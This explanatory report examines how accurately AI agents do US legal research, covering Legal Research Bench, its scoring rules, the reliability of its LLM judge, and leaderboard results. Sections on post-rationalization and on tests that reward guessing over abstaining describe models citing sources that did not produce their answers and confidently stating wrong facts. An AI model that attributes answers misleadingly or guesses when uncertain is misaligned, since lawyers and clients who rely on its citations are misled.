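# How reliable are AI agents at legal research? Accuracy, reliance on retrieved sources, and answers drawn from memory

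## Legal research, language-model agents and the ways a citation can be wrong

Legal research is the work of finding out what the law is on a particular question and showing where that law comes from. Lawyers do it before they advise a client, settle a dispute or file a brief. They usually produce a written answer that cites authorities, meaning statutes, regulations and court decisions. Language-model agents now do this work too. A model receives the question, chooses its own searches, reads court opinions and submits an answer with citations. These answers are fluent and often right, but they can rely on repealed statutes, cite cases that do not support the point, or cite cases that never existed. Researchers have begun to measure how often these errors occur, mostly in US law.

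### What a legal researcher does

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of language-model agents, divides legal research into four parts: finding the controlling authority, verifying that it is still good law, reconciling conflicting statutes and cases, and writing an answer that brings them together.

Controlling authority is the law a given court must follow. On a question of federal law, a federal trial judge in Kansas must follow the US Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, which covers Kansas and five other states. The judge may find a decision of the federal appeals court in New York persuasive but does not have to follow it.

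An authority is good law if no later court has overruled it and no legislature has repealed or replaced it on the point at issue. It is easy to miss that a case has been overruled, because its text stays the same. The Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, its 1992 abortion decision, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), but the original *Casey* opinion is still available and contains no notice of this.

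Conflicts arise when a general rule and a special exception both seem to apply, or when two courts have interpreted the same statute differently. The researcher then has to decide whether the rule applies to the client's facts. Drozdov and colleagues point out that a missed exception or an outdated rule can change the legal conclusion. An answer that is mostly right may therefore be of little use.

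The standard format for legal citations lets anyone with a law library find the source, according to High Point University's library guide *legal citations*. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives this example of a US case citation: *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993).

| Part | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | *Aves v. Shah* | The parties |
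| Volume | 997 | The volume to open |
| Reporter | F.2d | The series of volumes: here the Federal Reporter, second series |
| First page | 762 | Where the decision begins |
| Pincite | 767 | The exact page with the passage in question |
| Court | 10th Cir. | The Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit |
| Year | 1993 | When the court decided the case |

Some of this information is redundant, which makes a citation easier to check. The volume, reporter and first page are enough to find the case, and the name, court and year must then match what the reader finds there. The reporter also helps identify the court. Peking University's *Citing Cases*, another library guide, pairs the abbreviation "U.S." with the Supreme Court, and "F.", "F.2d", "F.3d" and "F.4th" with the federal appeals courts. Many decisions never appear in a printed reporter, so lawyers cite them by a database number such as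 2019 WL 1396975, where WL stands for Westlaw, a subscription service.

### Memory, retrieval and agents

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, which it learns to do from a very large body of existing text. That text stops at a fixed date, the knowledge cutoff, and the model learns the text's errors and outdated information along with the rest, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains. A model's parametric memory, or memory for short, is whatever it can state from this training alone (the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). In a closed-book test, the model can't look anything up and must rely on memory. It will probably give the correct year for *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, because so many texts mention it. For an obscure case, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh,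 Surani and colleagues, 2025) warns that it may produce a realistic-sounding year that is wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, help explain why a model gives a wrong year instead of leaving it blank. They separate regular patterns, such as spelling and grammar, from arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday. A model learns the patterns through repetition, but no pattern predicts a birthday. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also be used to sort valid statements from invalid ones, and they prove that the error rate of what it writes is at least roughly twice the error rate of that sorting. Where nothing in the data separates valid from invalid, the sorting often fails, and so the writing does too. In a simplified setting, they show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training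 text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

A case citation combines a predictable form with arbitrary details. The form (two names, a "v.", a number, a reporter, another number, a court and a year) recurs throughout legal writing, so a model learns it well. But which numbers belong to which names is arbitrary, and for most cases the training text seldom or never repeats the pairing. A model can therefore produce a well-formed citation to a case that no court decided. *PhantomBench* (2026) treats it as well established that models are more likely to fabricate information about concepts that are rarer in the training data, which is a particular worry in law and medicine.

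Later stages of training reduce these errors, and a model could in principle answer "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this answer by marking it wrong, so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

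In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system first compares the question with a collection of documents, by keyword or by a numerical measure of similar meaning, and selects a handful. The program then adds those documents to the model's prompt along with the question, and the model writes its answer with that text available. For the obscure case, the system would look up the record and the model would only have to copy the year. The search step is harder in law than it sounds. Magesh and colleagues note that a passage may closely match the wording of the question and still come from the wrong state or decade.

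In its basic form, RAG searches once and then writes. An agent decides what to do next and how often to search. The agents in Drozdov and colleagues' test can search the web, search CourtListener (a free database of US court opinions), fetch and store the full text of an opinion or web page, ask questions about the stored text, and submit an answer. An agent might search for a phrase, open two opinions, notice that one cites an amended statute, look for the amendment, and only then write. Researchers call the record of these steps a trajectory. OpenAI and Google sell general-purpose agents of this kind as "deep research". *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes the same loop in these products, which write a query, read the results, identify what is missing, search again, and finally compose a report with citations.

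In both designs, the model that writes the final answer can still draw on what it learned in training. Magesh and colleagues describe how this can cause errors in law. If a model saw a general rule far more often than its exception during training, it may apply the rule even when the prompt includes the document that sets out the exception.

### Five kinds of false citation

A false citation either cites a case that does not exist or misstates a real case's name, page, words or holding. Invented cases are the best-known kind, largely because of *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which lawyers cited several. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson identified five kinds of false citation in court filings, then planted examples of each in excerpts from real briefs to test whether software could find them. The list below orders the kinds from easiest to hardest for a reader to notice.

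1. Non-existent case. In a federal lawsuit in Nevada, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case, and one search in a complete database is enough to find that out.
2. Mismatched name. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with the number 2019 WL 1396975, which belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a decision of a federal court in New York. Here the search does return a case, so a checker who looks only for a hit will miss the error.
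3. Wrong pincite. The researchers changed "830 F.3d at 514" to "830 F.3d at 511". The case is the right one, but the passage is not on that page, and the reader needs a copy with the official page numbers to see it.
4. Altered quotation. A brief quoted a court as writing that a dispute "falls within those carve-outs", and the researchers changed this to "resides within those exclusions". The sense survives, but the court never wrote those words. Only a word-by-word comparison with the opinion brings this out.
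5. Misrepresented holding. The holding is what the court decided. A defense lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real decision, for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The decision contains nothing of the kind, which a reader can learn only by reading it and understanding it.

The order of difficulty is different for software. An agent running on GPT-5 found every planted non-existent case but only about half of the wrong pincites, and it did worse on pincites than on misrepresented holdings. Liu and colleagues attribute the missed pincites largely to limited access, because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers, which for many cases only Westlaw and its competitor Lexis supply.

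A citation can be free of all five faults and still mislead. Magesh and colleagues report that Lexis+ AI, a research tool built on RAG, answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" test from *Casey* about two years after the Supreme Court had discarded that test. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned and that does describe *Casey*. To catch the mistake, a lawyer would have to open *Reynolds*, see that the passage depends on *Casey*, and know what happened to *Casey*. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than outright inventions because they are harder to spot.

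### Correct, grounded, and reliant on the retrieved text

Whether an answer is right is therefore a separate question from whether its citations are sound. An answer is correct if it states the law accurately, whatever it cites. It is grounded if the authorities it cites exist and support the claims attached to them. It relies on retrieved text if the model derived the answer from the documents it fetched, so that different documents would have led to a different answer. People who discuss the accuracy of legal AI often confuse these properties, and an invented example shows how an answer can have some of them without the others.

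Suppose a lawyer asks an agent how long a landlord in an imaginary state has to return a tenant's deposit. The right answer is thirty days, and the state's supreme court applied that rule in *Hale v. Orchard Homes*. If the agent answers "thirty days" but cites a real case about eviction notices that never mentions deposits, its answer is correct but not grounded.

Or it might answer "thirty days" and cite *Hale*. This answer is both correct and grounded, and a lawyer who looks up *Hale* will find the rule there. But the agent could have produced the same text in two ways. It may have opened *Hale*, read the rule and written it down, or it may have written "thirty days" from what it learned in training and then looked for a case to cite.

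Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term "post-rationalization" for cases where a model answers from memory and finds a source afterward. In their example, a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document containing that sentence. They call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Earlier evaluations had mostly tested for support and not for causal effect.

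When an answer is right and the cited source supports it, it hardly matters for that one question whether the agent took the answer from the source or from memory, but it does matter when the law changes or the facts are unusual. Suppose the legislature cuts the period from thirty days to twenty-one. An agent that works from what it reads will change its answer once its search finds the new statute. An agent that works from memory will keep writing "thirty days", and it will still find *Hale*, a real decision that plainly states the old rule, to cite in support. Or suppose *Hale* makes an exception for furnished rooms and the client rented one. An agent that reads the opinion can find the exception, while the model's memory probably holds only the general rule.

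An answer can rely on retrieved text and still be wrong. An agent that follows an outdated document will give an outdated answer, and the Lexis+ AI answer went wrong by repeating what was written about *Casey* in *Reynolds*.

A finished answer doesn't show where it came from, so finding out requires changing the documents and seeing whether the output changes. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a simple experiment of this kind on citations. They gave a model five retrieved passages and asked who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited the passage about him. They then copied four words of that answer onto the end of a different passage, a plot summary of a Batman television episode, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, although it still had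 the Ledger passage.

The citation followed the planted words for 9% to 15% of the claims tested in three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, and for 3% in a fourth set drawn from other web pages. These results show that the model placed some of its citations by matching words, but not whether the answer itself came from memory or from the Ledger passage. The model was also small, with seven billion parameters, and the questions covered general knowledge, not law.

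## How a legal research answer is scored

The percentage of legal questions an agent gets right depends on what evaluators decide a right answer must contain and how heavily they penalize omissions. On Legal Research Bench, the test built by Drozdov and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.4% under one rule and 42.9% under another for the same set of answers.

### Questions, reference answers and rubrics

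Fifteen practicing US attorneys, averaging 15 years of experience, wrote and reviewed the benchmark's 413 questions. Each question comes with a reference answer (the "gold answer"), a list of authorities and a rubric. At least one other attorney reviewed each set, and the authors used AI only for light copyediting. Each question took about four hours of attorney time, and the team kept it only if the answer was objective enough for attorneys to agree on.

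One of the five public questions concerns a Virginia trucking company that needs two refrigerated trailers. The company picks the model and negotiates the specifications with the manufacturer. A finance company then buys the trailers and leases them to the trucking company, under a contract that makes the payments "absolute and unconditional". After four months both cooling units fail, and soon afterward the manufacturer goes bankrupt. Can the trucking company stop paying, and is the finance company responsible for the defects?

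The answer to both questions is no. Virginia has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial dealings. Under the Code, this arrangement is a "finance lease", in which the customer chooses the goods and the lessor mainly supplies the money. Once the customer accepts the goods, it must keep paying even if they break, and the lessor gives no implied warranty of their quality. A researcher has to classify the lease correctly, find the sections on finance leases and apply them to the facts.

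The rubric for this question has twelve criteria. Across the benchmark, rubrics have between 1 and 31 criteria, 9.4 on average, and each criterion is worth one, two or three points. In every rubric, at least one three-point criterion covers the central legal conclusion. The attorneys included only criteria they considered necessary for a correct answer, and they considered meeting all of them sufficient.

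A rubric also makes grading easier, because the grader doesn't need to know Virginia leasing law to see whether an answer calls the contract a finance lease. Without a rubric that gives the correct answer, a language model judges legal questions poorly. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a language model trained partly for legal work, describes rubrics that cover only the quality of reasoning, on the ground that a judge without access to documents cannot reliably verify correctness.

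### Time limit and source check

Every agent gets the same five tools for searching, reading and storing documents and for submitting an answer. Storage matters because some opinions are too long for a model to process at once.

An agent has three hours per question, with no limit on the number of steps. Drozdov and colleagues chose a time limit because it resembles real research and allows a fair comparison between agents built in different ways. The limit hardly mattered for the first thirteen models they tested. 95% of runs finished within about 50 minutes, and no fully correct answer took longer than 1.9 hours. Newer agents work longer. On Drozdov and colleagues' leaderboard of November 5, 2026, one version of Qwen 3.8 Max averaged two hours and seven minutes per question, so the limit may now cut some runs short.

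The rubric lists the authorities a correct answer must cite. A separate check covers the web addresses the agent gives for its sources. If any address is invalid or leads to something other than the authority named, the whole answer counts as wrong. In the first round, 4.3% of runs met every criterion but failed this check. On the trailer question, the model Kimi K2.6 met all twelve criteria but failed because it cited no authority.

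The check should catch an invented case or a name that doesn't match the document. It would miss an altered quotation, a wrong pincite, or a real case that doesn't support the sentence it follows, unless one of the criteria covered the error. The benchmark scores only the submitted answer, not the steps behind it, so a pass doesn't show whether the agent took the law from its sources or from memory.

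### Why the two scores are so far apart

The main score is the all-pass rate, the share of questions whose answer meets every criterion and passes the source check. The secondary score, the weighted pass rate, is the share of available points that the answers earn.

Suppose a question has nine requirements and an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. On average it earns 90% of the points, but its chance of meeting all nine is 0.9⁹, or 39%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

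| Chance of meeting each requirement | All of 6 | All of 9 | All of 13 | All of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 13% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 53% | 39% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 74% | 63% | 51% | 5% |
| 99% | 94% | 91% | 88% | 55% |

In practice, failures are correlated. An agent that mistakes the trailer contract for an ordinary lease will probably miss every criterion that depends on the classification, while an agent that finds the right part of the code may meet several at once. Some questions are also harder than others for every model. Drozdov and colleagues measured this with an intraclass correlation, which would be 0 if whether models passed or failed did not depend on the question, and 1 if all models always passed or failed the same questions together. They found a value of 0.40.

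When misses cluster in this way, more answers have none. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the points. If it met each of nine independent requirements at that rate, it would meet all nine in 24% of answers, but its actual all-pass rate was 42.9%. The comparison is rough because criteria differ in weight and rubrics differ in length, but it shows that simple multiplication underestimates the all-pass rate.

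Longer rubrics are still harder to pass. The all-pass rate, pooled over the thirteen models, was 41.8% on questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2% on questions with thirteen or more. Part of the gap probably arises because complicated legal problems are harder and also need more criteria. But the all-pass rate also depends on how finely the authors divide a good answer, so rates from different benchmarks are not comparable.

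An extreme case is the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, describe 1,250 tasks in which an agent receives a short instruction and a closed set of client documents and must produce finished work, such as a memo on a planned takeover. The takeover task alone has 57 criteria, and the average is about 60. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, a leaderboard for this benchmark, the leading model on November 19, 2026 met 96.3% of the criteria and passed 27.1% of the tasks. (Vals AI is the model-testing company behind Legal Research Bench.)

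Mistakes in the rubric also matter more under an all-pass rule, because one impossible criterion makes every agent fail the task. With partial credit, it would remove only about a sixtieth of the task's score. The same leaderboard runs on 120 private tasks, from which Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met. Those criteria could have made as many as 17 tasks impossible to pass.

### Is a partly correct answer worth anything?

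Drozdov and colleagues chose all-pass because an answer that lacks a critical point can still look sound, which they think may make it more dangerous than one that is simply wrong. Grupen and colleagues similarly argue that a takeover memo that identifies eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful". A missed risk could change the price of the deal, or surface only after the deal has closed.

Two months earlier, Harvey had taken a more lenient view of legal research. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) presented BigLaw Bench: Research, the company's set of hard research problems in US case law. To select the problems, the team had to decide how poor an answer must be before it stops helping a lawyer. They found that many partly correct answers still help. For example, an analysis that is slightly off but cites the principal cases gives the lawyer a head start. Answers that met less than 60%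 of the required criteria were generally unhelpful because they tended to miss critical steps, pursue wrong lines of analysis or be too superficial.

Toulme reports the 60% threshold as the team's finding but does not say how many lawyers judged how many answers. A plain percentage is also the same whichever criteria an answer misses, so an answer that meets six of nine criteria clears the threshold even if its central conclusion is wrong. A score on this set also would not measure performance on ordinary research, because Harvey deliberately selected problems that leading models could not solve.

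The results of Legal Research Bench give the lenient view some support. About 41% of the failed answers missed a three-point criterion. The other 59% met every three-point criterion, including the central conclusion under the attorneys' weighting, but failed on a criterion worth fewer points or on the source check. All-pass grading scores these answers the same as very poor ones. Drozdov and colleagues reply that the smaller criteria are often substantive too, such as a particular statute or a controlling case.

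Much of the disagreement is about how the answer will be used. A lawyer who plans to keep researching can start from a good list of cases and correct a weak analysis, but a client who acts on the answer as it stands can't. Even for the lawyer, an omission is harder to deal with than an error, because a careful reader may question an error on the page, while discovering a missing exception usually means repeating the search. The weighted pass rate is therefore a reasonable measure of how much material an agent contributes, and the all-pass rate is closer to how often a person could safely stop researching.

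All-pass grading also makes the results noisier, because reducing each answer to pass or fail discards information. For Claude Opus 4.8, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty from having only 413 questions, was 2.4 percentage points for the all-pass rate and 1.1 for the weighted pass rate.

### Averages, penalties and vetoes

Other tests combine criteria in ways that fall between these two rules. One test in *Thomson* scores 52 research reports on US and UK law by averaging seven dimensions, including factuality, completeness and conciseness. To score factuality, a language model splits the report into single claims and checks each against the content of the cited sources, which comes closer to testing grounding than checking addresses does. But with an unweighted average, a report that scores zero on factuality and full marks on everything else would still get 86%.

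The same team used a geometric mean when training its model on other legal tasks. This method multiplies the scores and takes a root, so one bad score lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. If a draft gets 7 out of 7 on five criteria and 1 on the sixth, the ordinary average is 6 and the geometric mean is about 5.1. A draft of the wrong type of document gets zero, however well written it is.

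Answers can also lose points. *PRBench* (2025) gives positive weights to useful content and marks some statements as detrimental. The positive weights vary widely. In one task about secretly recording a police officer, an answer could earn ten points for recognizing that people can often see or overhear a conversation in a driveway, but only three for suggesting that the lawyer show the defense arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion to dismiss. *PLawBench* (2026), a test based on Chinese law, gives partial credit, but an answer that helps a client evade legal risk or avoid leaving evidence loses all its points.

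Such penalties address a weakness of Legal Research Bench, whose rubrics list only what a correct answer must contain. An answer could meet every criterion and pass despite a false statement on a side issue. Most models write answers long enough to include such statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words, compared with 536 for the reference answers.

*A Benchmark for Long-Horizon Reasoning with Dispute Resolution*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes ten general criteria for a good legal answer instead of a separate rubric for each question. The criteria include factual accuracy, legal relevance, reasoning, citation support and practical usefulness. They can be applied to a new dispute without hours of attorney time, but they leave more to the grader, who has to know the relevant law before judging whether an answer found it.

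### How far the LLM judge can be trusted

Scoring 13 models on 413 questions, with more than nine criteria per question, requires about 50,000 verdicts. That is more than attorneys could realistically give, so Drozdov and colleagues used an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. To check it, they had three attorneys mark the 341 rubric items for 45 answers to 15 questions as met or not met. They then compared three candidate judges with the attorneys' majority vote, which they treated as the right verdict.

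GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority on 87.4% of items. That figure alone is hard to interpret, because two graders who pass most items will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The attorney majority passed 67.7% of the items and GPT-5.4 passed 66.3%. If both had handed out verdicts at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 55.8% of items. Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible:

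kappa = (0.874 − 0.558) / (1 − 0.558) = 0.715

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The attorneys agreed with one another 83.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.644. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that the judge exceeds the human baseline.

That comparison probably favors the judge. According to the notes to their results, the human figure is the agreement between pairs of attorneys, while the judge's figure is its agreement with the majority of three, which is easier to achieve. When three people split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, but only one person disagrees with the majority. A pairwise agreement of 83.4% therefore implies that attorneys agreed with the majority on about 92% of items on average, more than the judge did, although each attorney's own vote helped form that majority. (Elsewhere in the paper they describe the 83.4%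 as agreement with the majority, which would make the comparison fairer.) The judge's results are good, but they don't show that it grades better than an attorney.

Of all 341 items, the judge passed 5.6% that the attorneys had failed (false positives) and failed 7.0% that the attorneys had passed (false negatives). This means it passed about 17% of the items the attorneys had failed and failed about 10% of those they had passed.

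Under an all-pass rule, one false negative fails a correct answer. If the judge's errors were independent, a correct answer graded on nine criteria would pass only about 37% of the time. False positives change the result only if every unmet criterion is wrongly marked as met. An answer with one unmet criterion would pass about 7% of the time, and an answer with several would almost never pass. Independent errors at these rates would push the measured all-pass rate far below its true value.

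The judge's errors also seem to cluster in the same answers, since its verdicts on whole answers matched the attorney majority for 86.7% of the 45 answers. The attorneys' own figure was 87.9%. Drozdov and colleagues consider their all-pass rates slightly conservative because the judge is a little too strict, but six disagreements are too few to show how large the effect is.

This is also why they did not choose the judge with the highest kappa, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It reached 0.726, but its errors were lopsided, with 2.9% false positives and 9.7% false negatives, so it would have marked more of the correct answers wrong. They also checked whether the judges favored models from their own company, and found that each judge agreed least with the attorneys on those models.

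A larger study of LLM judges gives similar results outside law. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,458 human verdicts on individual rubric items, including 1,615 on long research reports. It scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met items and the share of unmet items that a judge correctly identifies. GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on the research reports. The same calculation for the legal items gives about 86%. Legal criteria may be harder to judge, but the difference may also arise because Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria from their set.

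Judges commonly made two kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, or they demanded things the rubric didn't ask for, such as particular wording. GPT-5.4 tended to make the first mistake on research reports and the second on programming tasks, so a judge that is strict in one field may be lenient in another. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), another test of research agents, found that human and model graders disagreed slightly more often about the quality of references than about most other matters, which is a concern for legal research. They disagreed less often about mandatory criteria than about optional ones.

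Asking the same judge several times helps a little. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain comes within three to five votes, because further votes cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. But on the research reports, the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on average, so a panel of different models would probably catch more mistakes than one model voting repeatedly.

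*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) graded each run on Harvey's benchmark several times, using models from different families as judges, and averaged the results. Averaging balances strict judges against lenient ones, but it doesn't correct their individual verdicts. Artificial Analysis ran its own version of the benchmark, described in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). It used a single Gemini judge, replaced Harvey's tools with simpler ones and required agents to name their files exactly as specified. An agent's score on Harvey's benchmark therefore depends on which company ran it.

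### Guarding against remembered answers

A test of research doesn't measure research if the model has already seen the questions and answers in training, a problem known as contamination. As a first precaution, Drozdov and colleagues write each question around new facts. A model may have read many discussions of finance leases, but not one about this trucking company and these trailers, so it must at least apply the rule itself.

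Of the 413 questions, five are public, 200 form a validation set that developers can license, and 208 form a private test set. The paper's figures cover all 413 questions, but the leaderboard uses only the private 208, so that developers who train on the licensed questions gain no direct advantage there.

These precautions appear to work against memorized answers. When Drozdov and colleagues had the thirteen models answer once from memory, without tools, none got more than 8.7% of questions fully right. But a model can still apply memorized law to new facts. For example, it can use a memorized rule on finance leases without reading the statute, and it will pass if it then finds the right sections to cite.

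If the law on a question could change, the question includes the phrase "Answer as of" with a date, and the agent has to apply the law as it stood then. A question about abortion rights dated May 2022 would have a different answer from the same question dated July 2022, because the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in between. The date keeps the reference answer valid after the law changes, but it also means the agent has to disregard any later law that a web search may turn up.

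The dispute-resolution benchmark from ICML removes facts from a case one at a time. Removing a fact that matters legally should change the answer, but a model that repeats an analysis from memory is likely to miss the change.

### What the score leaves out

All-pass grading needs questions with objective answers, so Legal Research Bench excludes questions of strategy, negotiation and client counseling, as well as any on which competent attorneys would reasonably disagree. It covers only US law, in English.

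The scoring also gives no credit for admitting uncertainty. An agent that writes "I could not find the controlling case" fails, just like an agent that confidently cites the wrong one. Kalai and colleagues criticized the same incentive to guess in tests of general knowledge, where a guess can only help the score. The two answers are very different for a lawyer, because the first shows where more work is needed.

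Some other legal tests do score this behavior. *LexRubric* (2026) has separate grading categories for responding under uncertainty and for seeking missing information. In *PLawBench*, simulated clients tell confused stories and conceal important evidence, and the model earns points for asking the right follow-up questions. In a dispute involving a company, for example, it earns one point for asking what role the wife of someone involved has played in the business.

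Each model answered each question only once, so an all-pass rate of 43% could mean that an agent always succeeds on the same 43% of questions, or that it has a 43% chance on every question and would succeed on different ones if run again. The first agent would be much easier to work with, because a lawyer could learn which kinds of questions to give it. The published standard errors cover the uncertainty from the choice of questions, but not this variation between runs.

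Drozdov and colleagues report no score for human lawyers answering the same questions under the same rule. The attorneys who wrote the rubrics could see the reference answers, and a competent attorney working alone for three hours might also miss one criterion in nine. An earlier study of commercial products, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, included a control group of lawyers but used different questions and a different rubric. The all-pass rate therefore measures how far agents fall short of a complete answer, but not how they compare with lawyers.

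## How often agents with search tools give a complete answer

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Drozdov and colleagues' leaderboard for Legal Research Bench of November 5, 2026, giving a complete answer to 55.8% of the questions (the all-pass rate). In the original paper, the best of thirteen models reached 42.9%.

### The first thirteen models

Drozdov and colleagues gave all 413 questions to thirteen models released between February and June 2026. The table lists the models' scores and the average number of authorities cited, tool calls made and dollars spent per question.

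| Model | All-pass rate | Weighted pass rate | Authorities cited | Tool calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.6 | 28.7 | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 9.0 | 66.8 | $7.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 10.8 | 52.1 | $2.46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.2% | 82.7% | 8.5 | 45.1 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 83.2% | 7.9 | 47.0 | $1.37 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 29.8% | 80.1% | 8.9 | 52.6 | $0.36 |
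| GLM-5.1 | 27.6% | 76.8% | 7.6 | 43.9 | $0.39 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25.2% | 78.4% | 7.0 | 37.9 | $1.44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.2% | 80.9% | 6.2 | 50.7 | $0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8% | 75.4% | 4.0 | 21.5 | $0.79 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% | 4.7 | 112.3 | $1.74 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15.3% | 68.8% | 4.0 | 24.4 | $0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 4.4 | 94.4 | $1.90 |

The models differ much more in how often they give complete answers than in partial credit. GPT-5.4-mini earned 68% of the available points, somewhat less than Claude Opus 4.8, but gave fewer than a third as many complete answers. MiniMax-M3 gave complete answers to 29.8% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 23.2%, even though each earned about 80% of the points, presumably because DeepSeek-V4-Pro's omissions were spread across more of its answers.

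### The leaderboard since then

The leaderboard covers 91 models and uses only the 208 private test questions, so its percentages have a different base from the paper's. The scores are still comparable because the two sets of questions are about equally hard. All thirteen models in the paper are also on the leaderboard, and their scores differ by less than a point. Claude Opus 4.8's score changed the most, from 42.9% to 43.75%. Gemini 4 Carbon's 55.77% is 116 of the 208 questions, 25 more than the previous best score.

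Most of that rise came quickly. Claude Opus 5 already led the leaderboard on August 17 with 55.29%. Over the next eleven weeks, the top score rose by the equivalent of one question.

Newer models from the same company don't always do better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4% and ranked 36th, behind the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50.5%, below Claude Opus 5. The newest releases from both companies came too late for this list. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17.

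### Which ranks are distinguishable

A single question separates the first four places on the leaderboard. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a standard error of 3.46 percentage points, or about seven questions, for the fourth-place model, Claude Fable 5.1. The model declines some requests for safety reasons, so Vals AI ran it with two other Anthropic models as substitutes. If the answers that needed a substitute count as failures, its score drops from 55.29% to 54.33%, and it falls behind Gemini 4 Argon.

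Standard errors for single models make close comparisons look more uncertain than they are, because every model answers the same questions. McNemar's test, a sharper method, counts only the questions that one model passed and the other failed. Drozdov and colleagues found 91 such questions for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, of which Opus passed 52 and GPT-5.5 passed 39. If the two models were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one that passed, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 17% of the time, so the test doesn't show that Opus is better.

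Of the twelve pairs of neighbors in the paper's ranking, only two differ at the usual 5% threshold:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6 is ahead of GLM-5.2 (57 questions to 27, p = 0.001).
- Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is ahead of Kimi K2.6 (43 to 21, p = 0.006).

Drozdov and colleagues conclude that the results support tiers rather than a strict order. The two breaks divide the list into groups of three, seven and three. Running twelve tests makes a false difference more likely, and a threshold adjusted for that (0.05 divided by 12, or about 0.004) would keep only the upper break. Models within a group can also differ, because several gaps that could each be due to chance can add up to a larger one that almost certainly isn't. GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, are both in the middle group but are more than ten points apart, over three times the standard error of the difference.

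Opus and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 22% of the questions. If the newer models disagree about as often, then by the same arithmetic one must lead another by about 13 questions, or six points, to be clearly ahead. By this rough estimate, the top nine models on the leaderboard are hard to tell apart.

The models also differ in which questions they answer completely. At least one of Opus and GPT-5.5 gave a complete answer to about 52% of the 413 questions, well above either model's own score. A lawyer who ran both would still have to work out which answer was complete.

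### What the failed answers lack

About 27% of the thirteen models' answers passed. About 30% missed at least one three-point criterion, 39% met all of those but missed at least one worth one or two points, and the remaining 4% failed only the source check.

The figure of 30 is best read as an upper limit on wrong conclusions, because a rubric can have three-point criteria besides the one for the central conclusion. An answer that misses one of those may still reach the right conclusion.

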